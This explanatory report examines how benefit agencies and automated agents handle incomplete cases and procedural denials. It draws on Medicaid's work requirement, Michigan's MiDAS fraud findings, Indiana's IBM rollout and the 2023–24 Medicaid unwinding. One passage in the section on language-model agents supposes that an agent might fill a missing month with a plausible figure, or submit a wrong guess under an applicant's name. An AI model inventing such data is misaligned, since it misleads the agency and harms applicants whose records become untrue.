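# Automated agents, administrative burden and procedural exclusion: what a system should do when a case is incomplete

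## What administrative burden is and where automated agents now handle it

Administrative burden is the difficulty a person faces in dealing with the state, including the effort of finding out about a benefit and proving a right to it, and the strain or shame of asking. The term also covers citizenship applications and voter registration, but most of the research concerns social programmes. People who qualify for a benefit often fail to get it, or lose it, because of a problem with a form or payslip. Software that processes those forms can repeat the same failure across a whole caseload before anyone checks.

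The usual definition of administrative burden, from Moynihan, Herd and Harvey's *Administrative Burden* (2014), divides it into learning, psychological and compliance costs. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Surveys the paper cites found that 43% of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US tax benefit for low-paid workers, did not know about it. Psychological costs are stigma, stress and the loss of control over one's own affairs. In a survey of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them, 27% said they would not apply, and many did not want to be seen shopping with the stamps. Compliance costs are the forms, documents and interviews. In research on the same programme, now called SNAP, 40% of non-participants cited the paperwork.

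Of the three kinds of cost, Moynihan and colleagues found the strongest evidence for compliance costs. The evidence for psychological costs was weaker, and in one experiment, letters designed to reduce stigma did not raise take-up. Software affects compliance costs most directly, so the best evidence is also the most useful to designers. The same paperwork is harder for some people than for others, and Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, call burdens both a source and a consequence of inequality.

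Not every burden is a mistake. A programme for people on low incomes needs some proof of income, but the agency can choose who gathers it. Under one governor, Wisconsin told its staff on Medicaid (the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, run by the states under federal rules) to look for verification data themselves when a client could not supply it, instead of denying assistance. Under a later governor, the state kept people enrolled while they made a good-faith effort to find citizenship documents. Each instruction set a default, which is what a system does when the information it needs is missing or unclear, without changing who was eligible.

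### Procedural denial and churn

In a substantive denial, an agency finds that the person does not qualify, for instance because their income is too high. In a procedural denial, the agency refuses or ends the benefit because a step was not completed, and makes no finding about eligibility. Both reduce the caseload, so a fall in enrolment does not show which kind occurred. When Arkansas briefly ran its own work rule for Medicaid, most of the people who lost coverage had failed to file the paperwork correctly and on time, and fewer had failed to meet the rule itself, according to KFF Health News' *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements*.

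Someone who receives a procedural denial may be ineligible. They may have moved to another state, or found a job with insurance and seen no reason to answer the letter. If the person is eligible, the denial is a wrongful closure. Procedural exclusion consists of these wrongful closures and the claims that eligible people abandon. This is difficult for software developers to handle because an unanswered letter doesn't show whether the person is eligible.

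Auditors can partly check for wrongful closures by measuring churn, which is when people leave a programme and return soon afterwards, usually without having become ineligible in between. For example, a woman might lose Medicaid in March over an unreturned form and enrol again in May, after a pharmacist rejects her card. She is uninsured for two months, and the agency processes a closure and a new application instead of one renewal. If her circumstances didn't change, she was very probably eligible throughout. Counting cases like hers gives a minimum estimate of wrongful closures, because it leaves out everyone who gave up.

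### One renewal, from notice to appeal

A renewal is the periodic check that a recipient is still eligible (SNAP offices call it recertification). Medicaid renewals are about to change the most, because of a new work requirement. Under a 2025 federal law, adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through their state's Medicaid expansion must show 80 hours a month of work, volunteering or similar activity, or at least half-time study. Some groups are exempt, such as parents of young children and the medically frail. States must check this when a person applies and at least every six months afterwards.

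The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, set out the details in June in an interim rule, *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), which requires states to start by 1 January 2027. In November, CMS gave states the option of a grace period through 30 June 2027, according to KFF's *CMS Announces Optional 6-Month Delay for Enforcing Medicaid Work Requirements* (2026). During this period, states still verify everyone but suspend denials and disenrolments of otherwise eligible people who do not show compliance. In effect, CMS is letting states keep these people covered by default while the states find out whether their systems work. States have until 11 December to choose, according to Inquisitr's *CMS lets states delay Medicaid coverage losses over work rule* (2026), and a few, Nebraska first among them, had already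 planned to start early.

Oklahoma has published enough of its procedure to follow a case through the early steps. The later steps below follow the general pattern of US benefit programmes. Suppose a man in his thirties in Tulsa delivers meals through an app for a living and easily works 80 hours a month.

1. The notice comes first. In September 2026 the state agency began sending yellow letters to members whom the rule may affect, as the Oklahoma Health Care Authority announced in *OHCA Notifies SoonerCare Members About New Federal Work Requirements* (2026). The main thing it asks of them for now is a current address, phone number and email. If the driver moved last year and did not report it, every later letter goes to the wrong door, and his case may already be lost although nobody has asked him for a document.

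2. Next the agency checks data it already has. Oklahoma's draft rule, in the Oklahoma Health Care Authority's *OK SPA 26-0015 and APA WF # 26-06* (2026), puts the case record and automated exchanges with other agencies ahead of any request to the member, and for existing members it looks for at least one qualifying month in the certification period. If the records suffice, the result is an ex parte renewal, one made without asking the recipient for anything. App work often leaves no trace in an employer's wage report. An empty search result ends the case here only if the software reads "no record found" as "does not work".

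3. The agency then requests documents, in a separate notice that explains what the member has to send. The driver must receive it, understand it, and find something that proves his hours. The case can fail on an unread letter, on a bank statement where the office wanted an earnings summary, or on a photograph too blurred to read.

4. The deadline passes. Whatever default the designers chose now takes over. In November 2025 Oklahoma gave its processing time for verification documents as 35 business days, in the Oklahoma Health Care Authority's *George Kaiser Family Foundation Medicaid Updates Meeting Q&A* (2025). That is seven weeks. A document can arrive on time and still be waiting in the queue on the closing date, and a system that tests whether the hours are verified, without testing whether anything has arrived, would close the case of a man who did all that the agency asked. He could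 not have rung on a Thursday to find out, because the eligibility call centre did not open on Thursdays.

5. Closure follows, with a notice. No one has found that the driver works too little. If the notice gives only a general reason, such as failure to provide information, he still does not know which document would have saved the case.

6. He can appeal, or send the missing proof late, or apply again from the start. An appeal has its own form and its own time limit, so silence can end the case a second time.

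The person does nearly all the work of proof at every step except step 2, where the agency does it. The quality of the data check therefore matters a great deal, and the later steps deserve separate counts. A public commenter on Oklahoma's draft rule asked for such counts: how many people the state verified automatically, how many it asked for documents, how many closures followed from the work rule, and how many of those closures it later reversed. The Authority replied that it would consider data availability, system capabilities and privacy as it developed its monitoring, but it did not commit to providing the counts.

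### From rules engine to language-model agent

An automated agent is software that carries out steps of such a procedure. The oldest kind is the rules engine, a set of if/then conditions that people write in advance, such as "if income is below the limit and verified hours are 80 or more, renew." The same file always gives the same result, and an auditor can find the default in the code. Someone still has to decide what an empty field means. If the programmer let a blank count as zero hours, the engine will classify the Tulsa driver as idle every time.

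Other tools use statistical methods to handle a single step. A document reader, for example, recognises that a scan is a timesheet, extracts the hours and passes the number to the rules engine. It makes a different kind of error, occasionally misreading a digit, and the rules engine cannot detect that the 36 it received was an 86 on paper.

A language-model agent uses a model trained on large amounts of text to choose each step based on what it finds. Its designers give it a goal and tools for tasks such as searching a case file, drafting a letter or updating a record. It can interpret a supervisor's handwritten note that no one foresaw when the rules were written. But there may be no code that determines what happens when a month of payslips is missing. The outcome depends on the instructions, the model and the wording of the file, so two nearly identical cases can end differently. The agent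 could write to the driver and ask for the missing month, or it could fill the gap with a plausible figure. In practice, systems combine these kinds of agent, with a language model reading the mail and a rules engine closing the cases.

Whom the agent works for also matters. Agency-side agents process cases for the authority, while applicant-side agents fill in forms for the person. A chatbot on a state website that helps applicants upload payslips is agency-side, because the agency decides what it asks for and what happens to the answers. An applicant-side agent lowers the compliance cost directly, but by making claims easy to write, it can also leave offices with more claims than they can read. If it fills in missing information with a wrong guess, the agency receives a file that looks complete but contains an untrue statement under the applicant's name.

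### What the clerk used to do

Most of this began well before language models. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the change through the Dutch student grants office. Its officials once knew many of their students and handled incomplete files as an ordinary part of the job. They sometimes telephoned to ask how a student was doing, or contacted the dean, and they estimated parents' income when the parents kept a small shop without proper accounts.

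Computers arrived in the mid-1960s to store data and print letters. By the early 1980s officials could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed, and in practice they accepted it. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy, in which officials remain but work through a screen and within the options it offers. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in the forms and the computer decided alone. A person assessed an application only if the student lodged a formal objection. By the late 1990s applicants were entering their own data and the typists' jobs were disappearing. The result was what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and maintain systems and no longer handle individual cases. The Dutch agency that collected traffic fines went through a similar change, and at first it did not print its telephone number on the penalty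 notice.

The clerk's discretion in the old office was a source of unfairness. Officials gave a girl less than a boy on the grounds that she could sew her own clothes, and the head of the department turned down a student he had seen arriving by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research showing that the legal quality of decisions improves strongly when expert systems fully support them. But discretion also let a clerk pick up the telephone, or leave a file on the desk for another week because a payslip was probably in the post.

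According to Bovens and Zouridis, that discretion has moved to the people who design the system. They choose how to define vague terms and how to link databases, and they can get the law wrong. The Dutch student grants software, for example, applied an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that an administrative court rejected. A designer's misreading applies to everyone at once, whereas a clerk's affects only the files that clerk handles, and other clerks may read the rule correctly.

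More than 250,000 people in Oklahoma received the letter about the Medicaid work requirement, according to KGOU's *Over 250,000 Oklahomans received a letter about new Medicaid work requirements* (2026). Officials in other states have estimated that data matching might settle the cases of 60% to 80% of current enrollees subject to the rule. If Oklahoma does about as well, 50,000 to 100,000 people will get a request for documents in each round. If the default is wrong for one in twenty of them, it will wrongly close 2,500 to 5,000 cases per round. A computer can do this overnight, weeks before anyone reviews the first appeal. These figures are a rough illustration of scale rather than a prediction, since the one-in-twenty rate is invented and the matching rate is a forecast by officials.

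### Which states use agents, and for what

The estimate of 60% to 80% comes from *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026), the best survey of state plans so far. Between January and March 2026, researchers at KFF, a health policy research organisation, and Georgetown University surveyed Medicaid officials in the 43 states (counting the District of Columbia) that must apply the work requirement. They also held focus groups with officials from eight of those states. Six states said they planned to use AI to carry out the requirement: Arkansas, California, Maryland, Missouri, New Mexico and Oklahoma. Another 21 had not decided.

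| Planned use of AI | States, of the six |
|---|---|
| Processing documents and improving data matching | 5 |
| Supporting eligibility staff | 4 |
| Automating back-end steps | 3 |
| Dealing directly with clients | 3 |
| Searching medical claims for signs of frailty | 2 |

The three states whose tools will deal directly with clients are Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma. KFF Health News describes the tools' purpose as helping people identify and upload their documents. These are agency-side tools in the sense above.

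The small figure of six counts only what officials themselves call AI. Older, rule-based automated agents are already part of ordinary eligibility work, and 30 states told Tolbert and colleagues that they would have their existing vendors adapt their current systems. Deloitte, the consulting firm, is the vendor in 16 of those states. Officials in the focus groups were wary of newer products and described many of them as untested. One state said vendors' products were unlikely to supply data on the people it expected to find hardest to verify, including gig workers, the medically frail and people without a home. So the tools may well be weakest for the 20% to 40% of enrollees whose cases existing data does not settle.

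State officials also told the KFF team that they were changing their systems based on working assumptions because federal guidance had not arrived. The guidance came in June, and in October a federal court in Massachusetts ruled in a case that several states had brought over the medical frailty provisions. According to the list of documents in KFF's *Tracking Implementation of the 2025 Reconciliation Law Medicaid Work Requirements*, the ruling eased the burden of proof for that exclusion. Any agent that uses the June definition may now need correcting. Meanwhile, federal funding is encouraging more automation. CMS (2026) announced $200 million in grants for state systems and staff capacity, alongside more than $600 million in support that technology vendors had committed.

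New Mexico has said the most about which tasks it gives to software and which it leaves to staff. Paula Morgan, chief information officer of the state's Health Care Authority, told the news organisation Searchlight New Mexico that the agency has used an AI system since March 2026 to scan and identify timesheets, college enrolment papers and forms for volunteer hours. She said another tool writes standardised comments on cases for the staff who process them. The agency expects the work requirement to remove about 89,000 people from Medicaid in the state. Morgan was emphatic in Source New Mexico's *New Mexico one of handful of states using AI* that the software will not determine eligibility and that "caseworkers are making decisions".

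Oklahoma's assurance sounds similar, but it covers only the newer kind of automated agent. In November 2025, the Authority was asked whether people would be able to reach a human if AI wrongly denied them. It answered that AI would make no eligibility determinations and would only help with workflow and paper verifications. The agency's "eligibility system" would continue to determine eligibility. That system is also software, so an older kind of automated agent will still make the decisions.

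New Mexico's promise is the stronger of the two, but a caseworker who sees a machine's reading of a payslip and a machine's summary of the file is in much the same position as the Dutch official of the early 1980s described by Bovens and Zouridis, who was free to disagree but had little basis for doing so. Both promises also concern determinations of eligibility, and a procedural denial does not involve one. An agency could therefore keep either promise while its software closed every case in which the documents did not arrive.

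## Find out what the procedure does when nobody answers

Every benefit procedure has a default outcome when nobody answers, even if no one remembers choosing it. It may be set by a statute, the settings of an overnight batch job, or a ten-year-old letter template. Before an agency lets an automated agent work on its cases, someone should list each item that can be missing, how long the procedure waits for it, what happens when that time runs out, and whether anyone can undo the result.

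Michigan's unemployment benefit is a good worked example because years of litigation have documented how it operated. In October 2013, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which searched for claimants whose records did not match what employers had reported and then determined whether they had committed fraud. The table draws on *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in a suit by five former claimants.

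| What is missing | Timer | Outcome when it runs out | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's answer to a fraud questionnaire | 10 days online, 14 on paper | A finding that the claimant deliberately misled the agency, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment | Yes, through a protest within 30 days |
| Protest against the finding | 30 days | A letter demands repayment, penalty and interest | Only through a late appeal for good cause, which the notices did not mention |
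| Payment | Not stated | The state takes tax refunds, then garnishes wages | Yes, by refund, if the agency or a judge later reverses the finding |
| Employer's reply about wages | Not stated | The agency spreads the reported pay evenly over the period | Yes, if the claimant has credible earnings records |
| A working address | None | The other timers keep running | Only if someone notices the returned letter |

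The last two rows are easy to leave out because they don't seem like steps in the procedure. Michelle Davison's case shows why the address belongs in the table. In October 2014 the agency sent a notice to her old address in Flint, and it came back as undeliverable. On 29 December she rang about her online account and gave a new address. The agency did not send the questionnaire again, and seventeen days later it issued another fraud finding. She did not clearly remember when she had moved, but the returned envelope and the phone call were both in the agency's file. She won a late appeal in 2017.

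### Why waiting is a decision

Designers often make cautious software wait when it is unsure, which works if nothing happens in the meantime. SNAP recipients must send new income documents and complete an interview by the end of their certification period (Homonoff and Somerville 2019). If nobody renews the case by then, the benefit stops. Suppose an agent finds a payslip ambiguous on the 20th of the month and sets the file aside to review later. If the period ends on the 30th and nobody has reviewed the file, the agent has in effect closed the case. The agent's log will contain no denial, so an auditor who samples its denials will never see the case.

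Even quite short delays have this effect. *Program Recertification Costs* (Homonoff and Somerville, 2021) compared SNAP households whose offices had given them earlier or later interview dates. A later date leaves less time to rebook a missed interview before the certification period ends. Households with late dates were over 20% less likely to recertify, and those that failed for this reason lost an average of $600 in benefits over the following year. Most came back quickly, but a quarter stayed off the programme for more than a year. The households that dropped out because of a later date were as needy as the average participant, so the delay did not single out people who could do without the money. The delay doesn't save the office work either, since processing a new application takes on average twice the time and expense of a successful recertification, according to an estimate cited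 in Digital Government Hub's *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025).

To wait for an answer, an agent has to keep the case open, for example by extending the deadline or putting a hold on the overnight job that closes cases. If its designers have not given it a tool for that, it can only decide the case now or let it close.

Keeping a case open is also a choice, since the state may go on paying someone who no longer qualifies. Whether a case stays open or closes while an agent waits depends on rules outside the agent, which can change while its code stays the same. For example, in a state that adopts the optional grace period for the Medicaid work requirement, a person stays insured if an agent leaves a question about their working hours unresolved in May 2027. From July, leaving it unresolved could end their coverage.

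### Michigan, where silence meant fraud

The state wanted MiDAS to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's science and technology policy programme (STPP, 2024). Government Technology reported that the system ran without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and covered claims going back to 2007.

MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed branching rules that the agency had supplied. A mismatch between wages and claims triggered a questionnaire, and if no answer came in time, the rules led to a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant said the error was unintentional. The program could not assess intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. According to the allegations set out in vLex's *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, one yes-or-no question asked whether the claimant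 had intentionally provided false information, and the notice did not give the grounds for the suspicion. An older version of the form had warned that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new version dropped the warning.

Patti Jo Cahoo had drawn benefits in the first half of 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and the agency emailed her to check it, but she did not respond. A year later the agency billed her for $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. She admitted in evidence that she had been deleting the agency's emails and leaving its letters unread because she was no longer claiming. That may have been careless, but most people would do the same once they had stopped claiming, and it does not show whether she had lied in 2013.

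The timer for collecting a debt could run out even when the claimant had answered on time. Grant Bauserman protested in time against a bill for $19,910, and the hearings office sent the matter back to the agency. In June 2015, with the protest unresolved, the agency took his tax refund. In September it declared its own findings "null and void", and it later returned the money, as the Michigan Supreme Court recounts in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

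The 93% error rate that people usually quote for MiDAS comes from a first, partial review in 2016, when the system had flagged 53,633 cases in all, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That review covered about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The final review found a lower rate. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, which is about 44,000 reversals, or 70% of the total. Some people had more than one case, and Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency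 has put the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000.

According to the agency, most people whose fraud findings it reversed had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. If so, MiDAS was often right about the overpayment but wrong about the fraud. That is a partial but weak defence, because the penalty depended on the fraud finding.

The court cases took about a decade to resolve. In a federal suit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, the state agreed to suspend collection and review the findings, and legislators later banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. In *Bauserman*, four of the seven justices on the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution. The state settled for $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved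 by Court of Claims* (2024). Only people from whom the state had collected money without a hearing were eligible for a share, just over 3,000 people according to Bridge Michigan. Separately, the agency had said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million.

### How much of it was the computer

Human involvement may explain part of the gap between the 85% and 44% error rates, but investigators saw a different set of cases, so the rates aren't directly comparable. Investigators also worked from the same logic trees. The companies in the *Cahoo* suit argued that human examiners had decided at least four of the five plaintiffs' cases. The district court said this made little difference, because the trees compelled a fraud finding whoever applied them. In Hyon Pak's case, human involvement was limited to typing in answers Pak had handwritten in 2012 and opening the fraud issues. MiDAS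 closed them about four hours later.

In the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), interim figures for cases with staff involvement trace 72% of the reversals to one practice, averaging wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost her job. Averaged over thirteen weeks, her pay becomes $500 a week, and she appears to have been working in every week for which she claimed. This error didn't depend on automation, since a clerk with a calculator could have made it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency then reversed these findings unless the employer produced a weekly breakdown, which employers often failed to do. A missing breakdown, which had counted against the claimant in 2014, now counted in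 the claimant's favour.

In another 15% of the reversals, staff reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information was already on file but had arrived after the decision. A telephone call or a check of the incoming post would have prevented many of these reversals, so they are the closest the figures come to measuring the harm done by closing cases when claimants don't reply. The agency published no such breakdown for cases the computer decided alone.

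The law was also harsh before any software applied it. The director of the department that oversaw the agency said the agency could not lower the 400% penalties by itself because they were set by statute. Michigan had restricted eligibility for unemployment benefit two years before MiDAS arrived, so MiDAS alone cannot explain the later fall in the share of jobless people who qualified, from 40% to 27% by 2019 in Bridge Michigan's account. The software increased the volume of cases because it could work through old claims at night, faster than anyone could hear the appeals. The appeals backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

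FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, argued that it had only coded what the agency told it to, and agency witnesses confirmed that the agency alone controlled the logic trees and wrote the letters. CSG Government Solutions, the consultant and project manager, had advised that MiDAS should only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. But it had also devised the averaging policy and urged the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. In 2020 the court let the suit against both companies continue, holding that the plaintiffs' injuries were "fairly traceable" to them, a lower standard than the one for liability.

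The agency said that it generally agreed with the state auditor's criticisms and had begun to act on them. In 2023 a federal appeals court gave two of its supervisors immunity in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, reproduced on FindLaw. Before the state took any money, the four remaining plaintiffs had received questionnaires and notices, and had 30 days to protest and several layers of appeal after that. The judges held that no clearly established law forbade the forms, but did not decide whether they were constitutional. The procedure offered many remedies, but each required a reply from someone whose failure to reply had caused the problem.

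### Indiana's "failure to cooperate"

In Indiana the missing item was usually a document, and sometimes the client had already sent it. In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels said the state's welfare offices were plagued by errors, fraud and poor service, and announced that the state would modernise them. That December the state gave IBM a ten-year contract worth $1.3 billion. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, reconstruct what followed, partly from court papers.

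About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres. Previously, a caseworker had a list of families and guided each one through the whole application. After the move, the work arrived as separate tasks in a computerised queue, and a client who rang twice spoke to two different people. IBM required electronic copies of all records, so clients had to resubmit papers that the state held only in hard copy. About 11,000 documents were waiting to be processed in December 2007, and by early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had been lost.

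The eligibility rules made no allowance for this. Clients might have to supply 20 to 30 documents, according to the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represented claimants in court. One missing item was enough for a refusal, and the notice gave a standard reason such as "failure to cooperate in verifying income". The state's complaint in its later suit against IBM describes a woman with terminal cancer who missed her recertification interview because she was in hospital. She lost her benefits even though she rang the call centre to explain.

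Sheila Perdue, a disabled woman, thought she had done her best to provide everything the agency wanted, according to the ACLU of Indiana. Months later the agency sent a notice ending her benefits for failure to cooperate. The ACLU sued in 2008, and the Indiana Supreme Court decided the case, *Perdue v. Gargano*, in 2012. The state argued that its notices were adequate when read together with an earlier form that listed the documents it needed. The court held that people should not have to deduce which document the agency thinks is missing, and that notices giving only the standard reasons violated due process.

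A lower court had barred the state from denying food stamps for "failure" to cooperate, reasoning that federal law allows denial only when someone refuses. The Indiana Supreme Court reversed that order. It also held that Perdue was entitled to reasonable help with her disability, but not necessarily to a caseworker. The state could therefore keep denying food stamp claims by default when documents did not arrive, as long as it explained precisely what was missing.

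The Nation reported that by 2009 more than a million residents had lost benefits or been refused them, with a 54% increase in denials over the previous three years. The state stopped the rollout in January 2009 and ended the contract that December. Daniels called the plan a "flawed concept that simply did not work out in practice". IBM blamed unexpected economic, political and natural events. Its explanation had some merit, since a deep recession and serious floods had hit Indiana during the rollout.

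### Testing IBM's excuse, county by county

The rollout reached 12 counties in October 2007, 27 more in March 2008 and another 20 that May, then stopped with 33 of the state's 92 still on the old system. Wu and Meyer used the accident of where it stopped. They compared enrolment in automated and non-automated counties before and after the change, using records of nearly three million recipients, and left out the two most populous counties because they resembled none of the automated ones. The summary version of their model is

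$$\log(y_{ct}) = \mu_c + \lambda_t + \beta D_{ct} + \gamma X_{ct} + \varepsilon_{ct}$$

Here $y_{ct}$ is enrolment in county $c$ in month $t$. The term $\mu_c$ absorbs lasting differences between counties, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs anything that affected all counties alike that month, such as a statewide recession. $D_{ct}$ switches from 0 to 1 when a county is automated, $X_{ct}$ holds population characteristics, and $\varepsilon_{ct}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. The effect of automation is $\beta$. A second version estimates a separate effect for each quarter, which gives the one-year figures.

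| Programme | Enrolment after one year | Four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|
| TANF (cash aid for poor families) | 24% lower | No difference |
| SNAP | 15% lower | 3% lower, not statistically significant |
| Medicaid | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The design counters much of IBM's defence. Enrolment in the two groups of counties had moved in parallel beforehand, and unemployment continued to move in parallel afterwards. Leaving out the 26 counties worst hit by floods barely changed the results. The Medicaid estimate is the least secure. When Wu and Meyer accounted for neighbouring counties joining in groups, the short-run Medicaid effect was no longer statistically significant, and the SNAP and TANF effects were significant only at the weaker 10% level.

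The study measures the combined effect of the software, central document handling, call centres and the loss of a familiar caseworker, so it cannot show how much harm each one caused. The programmes required proof of eligibility in every county, automated or not, so that requirement alone cannot explain why enrolment fell further in some counties than in others. The new system made the requirement harder to meet, and staff became less forgiving when people failed to meet it. The contractor was not responsible for everything, because the state had kept control of policy and final eligibility decisions.

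Some of the people who disappeared from the rolls were probably ineligible, since the share of Indiana's SNAP cases with overpayments fell sharply after 2008. Only a follow-up of individual cases could count the wrongful closures. But people who left SNAP in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower than leavers elsewhere, and 5.1% higher rates of disability. Among applicants, by contrast, better-off people were more likely to drop out. So the extra burden may have screened new applicants tolerably well while it removed the wrong people at renewal. A second study of the rollout, Bhardwaj and Tabak's *Effect of Redetermination of Safety-net on Financial Distress and Local Crime*, found more debts in collection and more bankruptcies.

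The differences among programmes may be the most useful result for anyone drawing up a table of timers. TANF clients were poorer than Medicaid clients and might have coped less well with forms, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving all three benefits before the rollout. Over three years, this group's enrolment fell by 11.5% in TANF, 4.2% in SNAP and a negligible 0.02% in Medicaid, close to the pattern among all existing recipients. The same people were losing one benefit while keeping another. Wu and Meyer attribute most of the difference to the burden of renewing, including how often each programme required proof and how much help people could get with it. TANF required a renewal every six months, SNAP every six to twelve, and Medicaid typically once a year. The new work requirement will put many Medicaid adults on a schedule like TANF's.

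## Count the eligible people who are lost for lack of paperwork

Indiana's enrolment figures showed that people had left the rolls, but not how many of them still qualified. An auditor can estimate that number more closely with four measures. Each measure misses some people, so an agency that relies on only one can miss most of the harm.

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
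| Procedural share | Procedural closures divided by all closures | Whether any of these people were eligible |
| 90-day return rate | People back on the programme within 90 days, divided by people whose cases closed | Eligible people who gave up, or took longer to return |
| Eligibility on follow-up | People found eligible in a random sample of procedural closures, divided by the sample size | People whom nobody can reach, and income that appears in no record |
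| Reversals on appeal | Closures overturned, divided by appeals decided | Everyone who did not appeal |

Suppose an agency closes 1,000 cases and 690 of the closures are procedural. If half of those 690 people are still eligible, 345 of the closures are wrongful:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.69 \times 0.5 = 345$$

The agency's own system supplies the first two figures. The one-half share is an assumption until staff follow up a random sample by phoning people, checking wage records and working out whether each person qualified on the day their case closed. A sample of 400 from a large caseload would put the share within about five percentage points, or roughly 310 to 380 wrongful closures per 1,000. But if staff cannot reach 100 of the 400, and half of the other 300 turn out to be eligible, the true share could be anywhere from 37.5% to 62.5%. Trying harder to reach those 100 people would narrow that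 range more than drawing a bigger sample.

Homonoff and Somerville cite the economist Colin Gray's estimate that roughly half of the SNAP cases that leave the programme for over a month are still eligible. That share is a reasonable starting guess.

Appeals are the weakest of the four measures. If ten of the 690 people appeal and eight win, the reversal rate is 80%, but the agency has found only eight of its 345 errors. Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, all of which a count of appeals would have missed.

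### The Medicaid unwinding of 2023 and 2024

The 69% in the example comes from the largest round of renewals in Medicaid's history. During the pandemic, Congress paid states extra to keep people enrolled, and enrolment in Medicaid and CHIP, the related children's programme, grew from 71 million to 94 million. States resumed full renewals in April 2023, a process known as the unwinding. According to *Medicaid and Children's Health Insurance* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, states had completed 89.0 million renewals by September 2024 and ended coverage for 26.8 million people, 69% of them for procedural reasons. *An Examination of Medicaid Renewal Outcomes and Enrollment Changes* (Tolbert and Corallo, 2024) counted over 25 million closures by an earlier date and found the same procedural share.

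That makes about 18.5 million procedural closures. If half of those people were eligible, states wrongly ended coverage for more than nine million, but nobody followed up a national sample to find out how many were. GAO cited a federal estimate that 52% of Latino people who lost coverage would still be eligible, compared with 40% of white non-Latino people. Those are shares of everyone who lost coverage, so they imply 400 to 520 wrongful closures per 1,000, more than in the example. But federal forecasts of the unwinding were not very accurate. The government had expected about 15 million people to lose coverage, nearly half of them for procedural reasons, and Fortune (2024) reported that both figures were proving too low.

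Evidence also suggests that many of the closures were correct. The rolls had gone three years without normal checks, and at least 3.5 million people who lost Medicaid or CHIP obtained insurance through the public marketplaces, which mainly serve people with somewhat higher incomes. A study summarised by HMP Global Learning Network found only a modest rise in the number of uninsured people. CMS officials could not say whether 69% was unusual, because the agency had not collected these figures before the unwinding.

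The procedural share is also a poor way to compare states, because it depends on how many people a state removes for other reasons. KFF has warned that procedural rates change with the method of calculation. The last column below is the product of the other two, based on GAO's figures.

| State | Closures per 100 completed renewals | Procedural share of closures | Procedural closures per 100 completed renewals |
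|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 8 | 19% | 2 |
| North Carolina | 13 | 85% | 11 |
| Texas | 53 | 68% | 36 |
| Oklahoma | 51 | 82% | 42 |
| Utah | 53 | 90% | 48 |

A Texan whose renewal came up was more than three times as likely to lose coverage over paperwork as a North Carolinian, even though procedural closures made up a larger share of coverage losses in North Carolina. Maine's figures are low partly because the state paused procedural closures from August 2023 to August 2024, so people who had not replied stayed insured. GAO's calculation also leaves out pending renewals, which were 12% of those due in Maine.

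Return rates are also easy to misread. CMS found that about 14% of people who lost full coverage between April and December 2023 were back by March 2024. In the example, that would be 140 people per 1,000, or about 40% of the 345. The rate also varied in ways that had little to do with eligibility. It was above 15% for people enrolled because of pregnancy, partly because states were extending coverage after birth and reinstated some of them. It was 1% for people over 65 outside the disability groups.

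Older people may have the most stable incomes of anyone on the programme, so those who lose coverage and don't return may still be eligible. Penn LDI, a health economics institute, describes a 2026 study by Eric Roberts and colleagues of people who have both Medicaid and Medicare, the federal insurance for older and disabled people. Many of them live on fixed incomes. Nearly one in seven of those with low incomes lost all Medicaid coverage for at least a month during the unwinding, and fewer than a third of the people who lost it regained it within six months. An auditor who looked only at returns would conclude that most of the rest had been ineligible, but many may not have known how to re-enrol.

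### Arkansas in 2018

Arkansas offers the closest precedent for the new Medicaid work requirement. From June 2018, it required enrollees aged 30 to 49 to work 80 hours a month, do an equivalent activity or qualify for an exemption. According to *How Will Medicaid Work Requirements Affect American Healthcare?*, people had to report online every month and lost their coverage after three months of non-compliance or missing reports within a year. A federal judge halted the rule in April 2019, after 18,000 adults had lost coverage.

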